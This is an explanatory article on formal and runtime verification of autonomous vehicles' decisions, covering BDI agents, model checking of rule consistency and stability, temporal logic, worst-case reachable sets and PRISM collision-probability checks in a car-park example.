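# Runtime verification of an autonomous vehicle's decisions in every reasoning cycle

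## The decision loop and the checks made in it

Many times a second, an autonomous vehicle's software reads the sensors, chooses an action and commands the steering, throttle and brakes. Runtime verification means checking during the drive, with the data available at that moment, whether the chosen action satisfies a precisely stated property, such as "this manoeuvre cannot end in a collision". The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a requirement.

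Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, argue that a vehicle has to verify its planned manoeuvres as it drives, because every traffic situation is unique and modelling each one in advance is nearly impossible. They add that testing can show that a system is unsafe but cannot supply a better manoeuvre. A check inside the decision loop can at least trigger a better manoeuvre.

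### One cycle in a car park

In this example, a car is looking for a space in a car park at 5 mph, with a pedestrian walking ahead of it between the rows. Its rules require it to slow to 2 mph when a pedestrian comes within 6 m and to stop when one comes within 3 m. These distances and speeds come from a real parking vehicle described in *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues, 2021). The other figures below are invented for illustration.

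Each pass through the loop, or reasoning cycle, starts with sensor readings. For example, a camera image shows a person, and the lidar, a laser range finder, measures that person as 5.5 m away. Perception software turns these readings into a percept, a simple fact that the decision program can use, such as "pedestrian within 6 m". This step discards detail, so a pedestrian at 5.5 m and one at 3.1 m produce the same percept.

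The decision program in this example is a rational agent of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) type. The names come from psychology, but in the program they refer to sets of data. Beliefs are the program's current information about the car and its surroundings. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) defines desires as the plans that could apply at the moment, and intentions as the plans the agent has committed to carrying out. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) instead treats desires as goals, which is the more common reading. It also notes that beliefs may be partial or wrong. This matters for a car because, for example, a pedestrian hidden behind a van produces no percept and so no belief.

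Izzo and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent first updates its beliefs from the new percepts and lists what has changed. Each change is an event, here the new belief "pedestrian within 6 m". The agent then searches a library of plans, all written beforehand by programmers, for those that the event triggers and whose conditions its current beliefs satisfy. If it finds two, such as creeping past at 2 mph on a wider line and stopping to wait, both become its desires. A selection function picks one and copies it to the intentions, and the agent executes the next action of that plan. The sensors then take new readings, and the outcome of the action also comes back as a percept, so a failed manoeuvre can trigger a new plan.

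A faster loop runs beneath the decision loop. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes this loop in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The vehicle sends its state straight back to the controller, which corrects steering and acceleration at every step to stay on the planned path.

The check can sit at several points between plan selection and the actuators. Izzo and colleagues propose putting it in the selection function, where it compares candidate plans before the agent commits to one. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*, place it between the motion planner and the controller, where it examines a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*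 (Platzer, 2019) describes a monitor between the controller and the actuators that can veto single commands. A late check catches mistakes made anywhere upstream, including those made by unverified machine-learning components, but it has fewer options to choose from. At the actuators only one command remains to judge, and if it is bad, the vehicle has to use a fallback prepared in advance.

If creeping past the pedestrian fails the check, the agent can try the other plan, or keep this one and change the speed. When a check fails in the planner of *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the software gradually shifts the intended acceleration towards that of a fail-safe trajectory (a path to a safe state such as standstill) until a version passes. If none does, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it verified one cycle earlier.

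### Proofs before the drive and checks during it

Design-time verification proves, before the vehicle drives, that a model of its rules or control has a stated property. For example, it can prove that no combination of beliefs makes the rules produce both "stop" and "proceed" in the same cycle.

Model checking is one way to get such a proof. A program explores every state that a finite model can reach and tests the property in each. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) applies a tool of this kind to an agent's plans. If a possible execution breaks the requirement, the tool returns it as a counterexample. A toy model of the car park could have 18 states, combining three distance bands (beyond 6 m, between 3 and 6 m, within 3 m), three speeds (5 mph, 2 mph, standstill) and a pedestrian who is either approaching or not. If the requirement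 is that the car is always at standstill when a pedestrian is within 3 m, the model checker finds a counterexample in which the pedestrian crosses the 3 m line while the car is still doing 2 mph, because the agent only reacts to the new distance in its next cycle. The designer then has to decide whether to change the rule or the requirement.

Requirements like this one need a language in which time has an exact meaning, such as temporal logic. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". *FixDrive* (2025) gives the example always (speed < 60), which is true of a journey if the speed stays below 60 at every time step. Some versions of temporal logic attach time limits to the operators. The car park requirement could then be written as "always, if a pedestrian is within 3 m, the car is at standstill within one second".

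Runtime verification checks a property during the drive. In the classical form presented in Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026), a program called a monitor checks the execution step by step and gives a verdict of true, false or undecided on the execution so far. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains that a property that holds now may fail later, so a monitor may give a final verdict only when no possible continuation could change it. For the property "the car always stays below 5 mph", a single reading of 6 mph makes the verdict false. After an hour below 5 mph, the verdict is still undecided, unless the monitor also has a model that rules out every later breach.

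Runtime verification here also includes checks that use current data to predict what the chosen action could lead to. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) sees runtime verification as a complement to advance proof, since proofs depend on complete models and fixed assumptions, while a monitor checks the execution that actually occurs. Monitoring also relies on offline analysis, which Bollig points out is typically used to establish that a monitor is correct.

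### Four questions about one pedestrian

"Has the car been checked?" is too vague to be useful, because checks in this field answer at least four different questions.

A rule monitor checks recorded speeds and distances against a temporal-logic formula, such as the one-second stopping requirement above, to establish whether the car has broken a rule. It doesn't need to predict the pedestrian's movements or model the brakes, so it takes little computation and its results are hard to dispute. But it reports a breach only after it has happened. Ferrando describes predictive monitors that estimate a violation before it occurs, but these need some model of future events.

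Probabilistic model checking addresses whether the chosen action is likely to succeed. The model now gives each step a probability, and the model checker computes how likely a property is to hold. In the notation of such tools the query might be

P=? [ no conflict U≤20 passed ]

or in words: how probable is it that the car gets past the pedestrian within 20 steps, with no conflict until then? Let each step last one second, and suppose that the pedestrian walks on, rather than stopping for the car, with probability 0.3 in each of the next two steps. Walking on both times puts the pedestrian in the car's path. Creeping past then leads to a conflict with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and otherwise succeeds, so it scores 0.91. Say that waiting never leads to a conflict, but that the pedestrian clears the way in time with a probability of only 0.8. The agent picks creeping, and accepts a 9 per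 cent chance of conflict with a person on foot. A query that counted only conflicts would have picked waiting. So "most likely to succeed" means whatever the author of the query meant by success, and it is a different thing from "safe".

Worst-case verification considers everything other road users may lawfully do, regardless of how likely it is. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the goal legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The software usually computes a reachable set, which contains every state another road user could be in at a given time under stated assumptions, and uses it to find the area that road user might occupy. A trajectory passes if, at every moment until it ends, the area the car would occupy does not overlap the area any other road user might occupy.

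The arithmetic is simple for a car heading straight at one pedestrian. Let the car drive at speed v for one more cycle of length T and then brake at rate b, while the pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to speed w. The car comes to a stop clear of the pedestrian, whatever the pedestrian does, if the gap d between them satisfies

d > vT + v²/2b + w(T + v/b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it stops. The last is the distance the pedestrian can cover in the same time. At 5 mph (2.24 m/s), with a cycle of a tenth of a second, braking of 4 m/s² and a walking speed of up to 2 m/s, the gap must exceed about 2.2 m. The pedestrian, at 5.5 m, is well beyond that. If the pedestrian could run at 4 m/s, the required gap would grow to 3.5 m. A guarantee against "any behaviour" therefore covers only behaviour within the chosen bounds. Pek and colleagues first assume that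 other road users obey the traffic rules, then relax that assumption for an individual who breaks one.

Conformance monitoring tests whether the vehicle still behaves like the model that was proved safe. The proof applies only to the model, and Platzer illustrates this by noting that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball "car" makes no actual car safer. In the car park, the calculation assumed braking of 4 m/s², so each tenth of a second of braking should reduce the speed by at least 0.4 m/s. If the measured drop is only 0.2 m/s, perhaps because the floor is wet, the required gap is 3.9 m instead of 2.2 m, and the earlier safety check no longer applies to this car. The monitor detects this only when the car is already sliding. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes such cases from a wrong command caught before it reaches the actuators,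 which the software can replace with a fallback.

One vehicle can run several of these checks side by side. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), one verifier tests whether a planned trajectory is physically drivable and obeys the traffic rules, and another tests a fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case movements of everyone nearby.

### Why a verdict expires, and why it has to arrive in time

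The result of a forward-looking check holds only for the beliefs and model used to compute it. The check that passed at 5.5 m used the measured distance and speed, a limit on how fast the pedestrian can move, and a figure for the car's braking. One cycle later, the distance and perhaps the speed have changed, and the pedestrian may have started running, so the earlier result does not cover the new situation. For this reason, the loop repeats the check with each new set of readings, and Izzo and colleagues restart their model from the current beliefs before querying it.

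The results of these checks stay valid for different lengths of time. When a rule monitor returns "false", the verdict is permanent because nothing the car does later can undo the violation. A design-time proof remains true of its model whatever the sensors read. The verdict on a fail-safe trajectory holds until the car reaches its safe state, because the calculation already allowed for every move other road users could make within the assumed bounds. The car can therefore store the trajectory and fall back on it a cycle later. Repeating a check does not correct a false belief about the surroundings. If the sensors have missed a pedestrian behind a van, a check that runs ten times a second will keep passing wrongly until a sensor picks the person up.

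The check also has a deadline, the time by which it must finish for its result to be usable in the current cycle. Ferrando lists driving among the domains with strict real-time budgets, where delay is unacceptable. In the formula for the gap, lengthening the cycle from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds increases the clear space the car needs at 5 mph from 2.2 m to 3.9 m, with the same brakes and the same pedestrian.

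To stay within the time limit, designers can build the model beforehand and only query it on the road. This helps because building the model usually takes most of the computing effort, according to Izzo and colleagues. Designers can also simplify the model, but it may then fit the world less well. Pek and colleagues call for anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever time runs out. If their system cannot produce a new safe trajectory, for example because the computer has failed, the car carries out the last verified fail-safe trajectory, which it keeps in a separate memory.

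## Proofs about the decision rules before the vehicle drives

Every check in the decision loop starts from an action that the agent's rules produce. If the rules produce both "slow down" and "do not slow down" in the same cycle, or if the reasoning never ends, there is no definite action to check. Model checking can find both faults before the car drives.

### Rules that contradict each other and rules that never settle

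*Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2016) models an agent's reasoning as a Boolean evolution system. The system consists of predicates, such as "pedestrian near", and rules of the form "condition → new value of a predicate". At the start of a reasoning cycle, each percept is either true or false, while predicates that the agent still has to work out, such as whether to slow down, are unknown. The agent simultaneously applies every rule whose condition is true, then repeats this with the new values until nothing changes. In the parking vehicle described in *Verification-Driven Design, Simulation and Implementation of a Self-Driving Vehicle* (Al-Nuaimi, 2020), a timeout can also end the process.

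Suppose that the car in the car park has these two rules:

pedestrian near → slow

free bay ahead → not slow

Each makes sense alone. But if a pedestrian and a free bay appear together, the rules give "slow" opposite values in the same step. A rule set is consistent if this can never happen, that is, if the rules never make a predicate both true and false at once. A model checker starts from all four combinations of the two percepts, finds the one that goes wrong, and returns it as a counterexample:

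| Step | Pedestrian near | Free bay ahead | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | true | true | unknown |
| Next, if the first rule wins | true | true | true |
| Next, if the second rule wins | true | true | false |

The model branches here because the rules have no order of priority. If a state has k such conflicts, the model branches into 2^k next states. A test drive would expose the conflict only if a pedestrian and a free bay appeared at the same time. The programmer can fix it by changing the second rule to "free bay ahead and no pedestrian near → not slow".

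Some contradictions only appear after several steps. In a car-park version of an example from Qu and Veres, one rule is "pedestrian near → path not clear, and creep forward" and another is "path not clear → do not creep forward". Only the first rule applies in the first step, because the agent does not yet know whether the path is clear. In the next step both apply, and they conflict over whether to creep forward. Such a contradiction is much harder to spot in a list of fifty rules than in a list of two.

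A rule set is stable if the reasoning always settles in a finite number of steps. The smallest set that fails is the pair "b → not b" and "not b → b". If b starts as true, it becomes false, then true again, and so on forever. There is never a contradiction, because only one of the rules applies at a time. Loops like this can arise from rules that look reasonable:

slow → no collision expected

no collision expected → not slow

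not slow → collision expected

collision expected → slow

A car's decision rules can form a loop. If the car plans to slow, it predicts no collision and no longer has a reason to slow. If it then drops that plan, it predicts a collision and plans to slow again. Qu and Veres describe the same loop in a household robot that has to decide whether to stop an object rolling off a table. Al-Nuaimi points out that in a car, such unstable rules can prevent the agent from choosing an action in time.

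### The two formulas

Al-Nuaimi and colleagues write both requirements in computation tree logic, a temporal logic for models that branch. Each of its operators has two letters. The first is A for "on every path" or E for "on at least one path", and the second is X for "in the next step", F for "eventually" or G for "always". For predicates B₁ to Bₙ, the rules are consistent if

AG( ¬(EX B₁ ∧ EX ¬B₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬(EX Bₙ ∧ EX ¬Bₙ) )

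or in words: the reasoning never reaches a state from which some predicate could be true in one next state and false in another. This is exactly the branching in the table. The rules are stable if

AF( (AG B₁ ∨ AG ¬B₁ ∨ AG K₁) ∧ … ∧ (AG Bₙ ∨ AG ¬Bₙ) )

where K₁ means that the first predicate is unknown. In words: on every path, the reasoning eventually reaches a point after which each predicate stays true, stays false or stays unknown. The last option is missing for predicates with a known starting value, since those can't become unknown.

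Because a predicate may stay unknown, a rule set can be consistent and stable and still leave the car without an instruction. In the repaired version of the two-rule example, if there is neither a pedestrian nor a free bay, no rule applies and "slow" remains unknown, which satisfies both formulas.

Qu and Veres also give a stricter definition of consistency, under which no predicate may change its value within a cycle once it has one. Every loop then counts as an inconsistency, and they prove that a consistent rule set always settles. The strict definition suits percepts that are certain to be correct. If a percept may be wrong, the programmer may want another rule to correct it, for instance when a map shows that the "pedestrian" is a pillar. A relaxed definition permits such corrections, but stability must then be checked separately.

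### The result for the parking rules

Al-Nuaimi and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns the parking agent's program into a model for MCMAS, a model checker for systems of agents. They list 34 predicates. Most describe what the sensors report, such as whether a pedestrian, car or other object is in the inner or outer zone around the vehicle, whether it is in the vehicle's path or likely to cross it, and whether it is moving fast. The inner and outer zones extend 3 m and 6 m ahead of the vehicle, and 1 m and 2 m in other directions. The other predicates cover free parking spaces, predicted collisions and the vehicle's own actions. For example, a car in the outer zone and in the vehicle's path leads to the prediction "may collide", which leads to the action "proceed at 2 mph". If something enters the outer zone at speed, the vehicle stops instead of slowing.

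MCMAS explored 1,052,670 reachable states in 0.038 seconds. According to Al-Nuaimi's thesis, all seven formulas he checked were true, so the rules are consistent and stable. A million states is a modest number, since twenty independent yes-or-no facts are enough to produce that many.

The tool is fast because it stores whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of logical formulas, instead of visiting the states one at a time. Qu and Veres made the checks faster still with special algorithms for consistency and stability. For each predicate, the consistency algorithm combines the conditions of all rules that make it true with the conditions of all rules that make it false, then tests whether any reachable state satisfies both. The stability algorithm collects the states that lead only to themselves and works backwards to see whether every starting state reaches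 one of them. In their largest test, with 352 predicates and about 10⁹⁸ states, the general formulas took 2.2 seconds for consistency and 73 seconds for stability, while the special algorithms took less than a millisecond and 22 milliseconds. However, the test rules were copies of the same ring of 32 predicates, in which each predicate determines the next, and less regular rules may not compress as well.

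With times like these, the same check could also run inside the decision loop, as Qu and Veres intend. If some percepts are uncertain, the agent would try every combination of their truth values and reject any action that breaks a rule in at least one combination.

The proof that the parking rules are "consistent and stable" uses a consistency formula that detects only disagreement over a single predicate. "Stop" and "proceed at 2 mph" are separate predicates, so rules that activate both at once would pass the check unless another rule or formula states that the two exclude each other. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues do say that two different actions can never be active at the same time in their system.

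The proof also covers only the reasoning inside one cycle, during which the percepts do not change. If a pedestrian moves back and forth across the 6 m line, the car may switch between 5 mph and 2 mph from one cycle to the next, even though the reasoning in each cycle is stable. Neither formula expresses safety, so unsafe rules can satisfy both. For example, the single rule "pedestrian within 3 m → proceed at 5 mph" is consistent and stable.

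### The distance analysis behind the rules

To test whether the rules keep the car away from other road users, Al-Nuaimi and colleagues use geometry. They treat the car and the other road user as points that move in straight lines at constant speed, and add time as a third coordinate:

other road user: E + (vₑt cos α, vₑt sin α, st)

car: V + (vₐt cos β, vₐt sin β, st)

Here E and V are the positions when the car has finished sensing and deciding, vₑ and vₐ are the speeds, and α and β are the headings. The factor s, set to 1 m/s, converts seconds into metres so that distances in space and time can be combined. A rule counts as safe if the two lines stay more than 1 m apart for every possible heading of the other road user and every starting position outside the two zones.

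The time coordinate is included because the paths of the car and the pedestrian can cross safely if the two reach the crossing point at different times. Suppose a car is moving at 5 mph and a pedestrian crosses its path at a right angle at 2 m/s. With s = 1 m/s, the lines are more than 1 m apart if the two pass the crossing point at least 1.2 seconds apart. With s = 0.5 m/s, they must pass it at least 2.1 seconds apart, so a smaller s gives a larger safety margin.

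Al-Nuaimi and colleagues report that all their rules passed this kind of analysis, which they call simple. It assumes that the vehicle and the person each keep a constant speed, so it leaves out braking. The condition as written has no end time, so it can't hold for every heading, because a person can always walk up to a stopped car. It makes more sense as a test of the short period until the next reasoning cycle, when new readings may trigger another rule. The result is therefore much weaker than a proof about the vehicle's continuous motion, including braking and delays.

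### A fault in lane-change software

The parking rules passed their checks, so they don't show the faults a model checker can find in real software. *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) examined a module under development at Zenuity, a Swedish company that made self-driving software. The module keeps track of the stages of a lane change. One requirement was that the car always moves to the side it has indicated.

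Selvaraj and colleagues modelled the module as a state machine and added a dead end that the machine enters if a lane change finishes on the wrong side. The tool Supremica searched 1,522,117 reachable states in less than a second and found a counterexample, a sequence of 43 events that leads to the dead end. Under certain circumstances, the car could indicate right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left. A second model, in the specification language TLA+, gave a trace of only 5 steps because each step covers a whole function of the code. A road test could easily miss this fault, but developers can follow the trace back to its cause. The researchers consider counterexamples the greatest benefit that these methods offer to industry.

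However, they had to write both models by hand, and a model that leaves out a relevant detail may raise a false alarm or hide a real fault. They also tried to prove the requirement directly on code by rewriting the module in SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. Some of the proofs failed, and they couldn't tell from the tools' messages whether the code was wrong or the annotations that guide the proof were too weak.

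### Checking the agent program itself

Agent Java PathFinder avoids the translation by running the agent's actual program. It is built on Java PathFinder, a modified version of the virtual machine that executes Java programs. Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, the tool saves the program's state, follows one path, and later returns to try the others. Agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language, can run on it because the Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program.

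In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) use the tool to prove that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens, whereas a normal safety property would state that nothing bad ever happens. The proof therefore guarantees only that the agent never knowingly chooses something unsafe, but it doesn't require a model of the physical world. Each time the program requests percepts, the tool tries every possible combination of them, so the result holds whatever the sensors report. They leave the physical effects of an action to a separate analysis of the control system.

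One of their examples is a robot that searches for a person on a grid of nine squares. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot finds the person, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors are correct, the motors are correct, and the person does not move. Without the last assumption the proof fails, since the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time. The advantage of this method is that it states such assumptions explicitly, as formulas that anyone can read and dispute. In a car park, for example, the first assumption to reject would be that people stand still.

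Dennis and colleagues describe this kind of checking as typically much slower than ordinary model checking. The tool has to execute the program along every path, and trying every combination of percepts creates many paths. They therefore check one agent at a time and combine the results by logical deduction.

The vehicle examples are therefore small. Fernandes and colleagues programmed a taxi in Gwendolen that drives on a grid with fixed obstacles. They proved that if a collision is unavoidable, the taxi chooses an obstacle that would cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise one that would cause moderate damage. "Damage" here means damage to the vehicle, so the proof does not cover harm to people. The published scenario has one ride and three obstacles around the taxi. The tool explored 25,465 states, about a fortieth as many as in the parking model, although each state here is a snapshot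 of a running program rather than a row of truth values.

Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the taxi with plans for handing control back to a human. If the agent believes that it faces an unavoidable obstacle or a harsh environment, such as an icy road, and the human is ready, it gives up control. If the human is not ready, it sounds an alarm and then either brakes, for the obstacle, or reduces speed, for the harsh environment. They state these requirements as temporal-logic properties for the tool to check. For example:

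always, if the agent believes that there is an unavoidable obstacle and does not believe that the human is ready, it brakes.

A Gwendolen agent resolves some conflicts by the order of its plans. If there is both an obstacle and ice, the agent brakes because the plan for the obstacle is listed first. A Boolean evolution system has no such order and would apply both rules. But the property for harsh environments requires the action "slow speed" whenever the road is icy and the human isn't ready, with no exception for obstacles. Read literally, the property fails when the agent brakes, because the program treats braking and slowing as different actions, even though a passenger would surely want the vehicle to brake. Either the property needs an exception or the proof has to assume that the two emergencies never coincide. Programmers can get a formula wrong as easily as a rule, and the model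 checker only checks whether the rules satisfy the formula.

### Wrong percepts, likelihood and missing situations

These proofs cannot establish that a percept is true. An agent with no belief about a hidden pedestrian drives on, which is the correct decision under its rules. Trying all combinations of percepts does not help, because it shows only that the agent responds correctly to the percepts it receives. The proposal to test both values of an uncertain percept helps only if the perception software identifies that percept as uncertain.

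The rules also do not account for how likely events are. A pedestrian with a 1 per cent chance of stepping out and one with a 50 per cent chance can produce the same percept and therefore the same action. This is harmless when the rules require the car to stop for both. But when the rules permit several actions, they do not rank them, and Al-Nuaimi and colleagues use a probability calculation during the drive to choose one.

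Finally, the proof does not cover situations that the model cannot express. The 34 parking predicates include none for a wet floor or for a pedestrian who waves the car through, and the obstacles on the taxi's grid never move. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues call their limited rule set a proof of concept and expect real driving to need many more rules and predicates. Computing time may not be a barrier, since MCMAS has handled ten times as many predicates in a regular rule set. However, somebody still has to think of the missing predicates, and checking either formula does not reveal that one is missing.

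## A parking vehicle that recomputes collision probability every 100 milliseconds

The parking agent built by Al-Nuaimi and colleagues uses a collision probability to choose between the actions that the parking rules permit. In each 100-millisecond reasoning cycle, the agent builds small models of how nearby people and cars might move. The model checker PRISM then computes how likely the planned path is to bring the vehicle too close to one of them. The study combines the older ideas of computing a crash probability during the drive and writing an agent program in a form that software can translate into a probabilistic model.

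### Crash probabilities from Markov chains

*Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2007) computes how likely a planned manoeuvre is to end in a crash. In its example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) changes lanes to avoid a stationary obstacle while another car approaches in the neighbouring lane. The other car starts about 70 m away, at a speed between 3 and 8 m/s.

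Solving the equations of motion on the road for every possible starting point would take too long, so most of the work happens beforehand. The researchers divide the possible positions and speeds into small cells. For each cell, they compute the reachable set after one time step and measure how much of it falls into each of the other cells:

Φᵢⱼ = volume of (Rⱼ ∩ Xᵢ) / volume of Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the set reachable from cell j, Xᵢ is cell i, and Φᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from j to i. If 70 per cent of the reachable set lies in one cell and 30 per cent in the next, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. On the road, the software updates the probabilities of all cells step by step for both cars and adds up the probabilities of the cases in which the cars overlap. It also assigns probabilities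 to the other driver's decisions, who at the start, for example, is equally likely to be accelerating or braking.

The reachable sets are deliberately too large. *Online Verification of Cognitive Car Decisions*, a companion paper by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, explains that the manoeuvre is therefore guaranteed to be safe if the two cars' sets never overlap. The guarantee assumes that the other driver obeys the traffic rules. If the sets do overlap, the software computes the probability of a crash.

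Althoff and colleagues repeat the calculation whenever new sensor readings arrive, so each prediction must finish before the next readings. A prediction that covers k sensor intervals must therefore run k times faster than real time. Their method predicted 3.2 seconds of the lane change in 0.88 seconds on a laptop, which is 3.6 times faster than real time, but the car travels 13 m in those 0.88 seconds. To update a prediction of the same length every 100 milliseconds, the software would have to run 32 times faster than real time.

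Althoff and Mergel, in *Comparison of Markov Chain Abstraction and Monte Carlo Simulation*, later tested this approach against a simpler one, Monte Carlo simulation, which plays out many random futures and counts how many end in a crash. With the same assumptions about drivers' behaviour, they clearly preferred Monte Carlo simulation for estimating the probability of a crash. They preferred Markov chains for predicting which parts of the road other vehicles will probably occupy. So an exact calculation on a coarse model isn't necessarily more accurate than random samples from a detailed one. This also applies to PRISM, whose answers are exact only for the model it is given.

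### The LISA agent and its translation into Markov models

The parking vehicle's agent is based on LISA, the Limited Instruction Set Agent. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) presents LISA as a simpler version of Jason, an existing system for running BDI agents. In each reasoning cycle, Jason handles one event and executes one action while the rest wait. A model of a Jason agent must therefore track all the waiting events and plans, which greatly increases the number of states. A LISA agent handles all new events and executes the next action of every active plan in the same cycle.

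The programmer writes the probabilities directly into the agent program, specifying for each percept how likely it is to appear, after how many reasoning cycles on average, and with what variance. Izzo and colleagues give the example of a vessel that searches for sea mines and waits for instructions if the weather becomes too rough. The programmer assumes that the human operators will tell the vessel to continue with probability 0.6 and to abort with probability 0.4, in either case after five cycles.

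This is enough information to translate the whole agent into a Markov model. Each state consists of the agent's current beliefs, the latest events, and how far each plan has progressed. The program determines what the agent does in that state, and the probabilities determine which percepts may follow. If every plan has a different trigger, the agent never has to choose between plans, and Izzo and colleagues prove that a Markov chain can represent the agent.

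If two plans, such as creeping past a pedestrian and stopping to wait, share a trigger, the agent has a choice. The model must then be a Markov decision process, in which each state offers one or more choices, each with its own probabilities. A query to this model returns the lowest or highest probability over all possible choices, rather than the single probability that a Markov chain gives. PRISM computed that the mine-hunting vessel has a probability of at least 0.636 of completing its mission within 100 steps, whichever plans it chooses.

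Izzo and colleagues propose two ways to use such a model while the agent is running. In the first, PRISM evaluates a fixed list of queries and the agent turns the results into beliefs. A car could add the belief "collision likely" whenever the probability exceeds a limit, and this belief could trigger a plan just as a percept does. In the second, the plan selection function starts the model from the current beliefs, computes each applicable plan's probability of success, and selects the plan most likely to succeed. An agent can use both methods, but the second only helps when several plans apply.

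The decisions in these early examples are not very urgent. In one, a vessel with 15 units of fuel has to explore two areas, and bad weather doubles the fuel it needs for each part of an area. The agent decides whether to stay or move to the other area by comparing the probability of completing the mission in each case. It can wait a few seconds for the answer, but a car approaching a pedestrian can't. *A stochastically verifiable decision making framework for autonomous ground vehicles* (Al-Nuaimi, Qu and Veres, 2018) applied the approach to road vehicles, and the 2021 parking study builds on that work.

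### One cycle in the car park

The parking vehicle is a Tata Ace, a small electric truck, fitted with a lidar on the roof, a stereo camera at the front and eight ordinary cameras. The PRISM check ran only on a simulated copy of the truck, according to Al-Nuaimi.

In the published scenario, the vehicle is looking for a parking space at 5 mph. A pedestrian and a car are coming towards it side by side, with a narrow gap between them. With the vehicle's lidar at (0, 0), the pedestrian is at (2.5, 10) and the other car is at (−0.5, 8), measured in metres to the side and metres ahead. The agent ignores a second pedestrian, who is standing still off to one side, outside both safety zones.

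At the start of the cycle, the cameras recognise the pedestrian and the car. The software finds the lidar points for each one, which give its distance, direction and speed.

The agent then finds the permitted actions by applying the rules that the researchers checked beforehand, which set a 6 m slow zone and a 3 m stop zone. The agent's program also has a plan for generating a new path around moving vehicles between 6 and 12 m away. To keep the vehicle and a pedestrian from each waiting for the other, the vehicle plays a recorded message telling people that they are free to move. In the published scenario, the pedestrian and the other car are both more than 6 m away, so the rules permit the vehicle to continue at 5 mph. The probability calculation extends further ahead than the zones.

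Next, the agent generates a probabilistic timed program to model each moving object and another to model the vehicle itself. Such a program has a set of locations, variables such as an object's coordinates, and one or more clocks. It moves from one location to the next within a given time window, and a move can have several possible outcomes, each with its own probability.

The vehicle's own model has no branches. It follows the planned path in six steps of about 1.5 m and ends 9 m ahead. Its first transition amounts to this:

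if step = 0 and 1 ≤ clock ≤ 2, then set step to 1, move to 1.5 m ahead and reset the clock.

In the pedestrian's model, the pedestrian first stops with probability 0.1, keeps walking in the same lane with probability 0.6, or changes lanes to walk behind the other car with probability 0.3. Later branches determine whether the pedestrian keeps the same pace or slows down. The other driver slows down with probability 0.6, continues at the same speed with probability 0.3, or stops with probability 0.1.

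The agent requires a distance of at least 1 m between the vehicle at (x₁, y₁) and the pedestrian at (x₂, y₂):

φ: (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 1

The query to PRISM is

Pmax=? [ F ¬φ ]

or in words: what is the highest probability that the two eventually come closer than 1 m? There is a highest probability because the models leave the exact timing of each step open. PRISM assumes whichever timing makes a close approach most likely. The answer is therefore a worst case as far as timing is concerned, but it weighs the pedestrian's possible decisions by their probabilities.

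| | States in the model | Highest probability of coming within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,238 | 0.252 |
| Other car | 659 | 0.003 |

PRISM returned both results within one reasoning cycle. In his thesis, Al-Nuaimi sets the limit on collision probability at 0.5 for demonstration. If the probability is higher, the agent rejects the plan and looks for a safer one in its library. A probability of 0.252 is below the limit, so the vehicle continues on its path. If PRISM does not return a result in time, the agent postpones its decision and the vehicle slows down or stops if necessary. Al-Nuaimi reports that this never happened in his tests.

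Continuing with a 0.252 probability is less dangerous than it may sound, because this is the chance of coming within 1 m of the pedestrian, not of hitting them. The model also has the vehicle follow its path to the end whatever happens, whereas the simulated vehicle's safety rules would make it slow down or stop once the pedestrian entered its safety zones. Al-Nuaimi relies on these rules to prevent an accident if the agent chooses badly, though the ride would then be less smooth.

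### How the choice can change in the next cycle

In an invented example, a pedestrian is 8 m ahead, so the rules permit both the normal speed of 5 mph and the reduced speed of 2 mph. The vehicle comes too close if the pedestrian continues towards its path and then fails to slow down in time. The probability that the pedestrian continues is 0.6 at either speed. At 5 mph, the probability that the pedestrian then fails to slow down is 0.4, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At 2 mph, the pedestrian has more time to react, so this probability falls to 0.05 and the risk is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

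In the next cycle, the sensors show that the pedestrian is already slowing down. The probability that they will continue falls to 0.2, which changes both results:

| | Pedestrian continues | Risk at 5 mph | Risk at 2 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Next cycle | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The agent's selection rule determines how it uses these numbers. If it always picks the plan with the lowest risk, it drives at 2 mph in both cycles. With Al-Nuaimi's limit of 0.5, it could drive at 5 mph in both. With a limit of 0.1, it would slow down in the first cycle and speed up again in the next.

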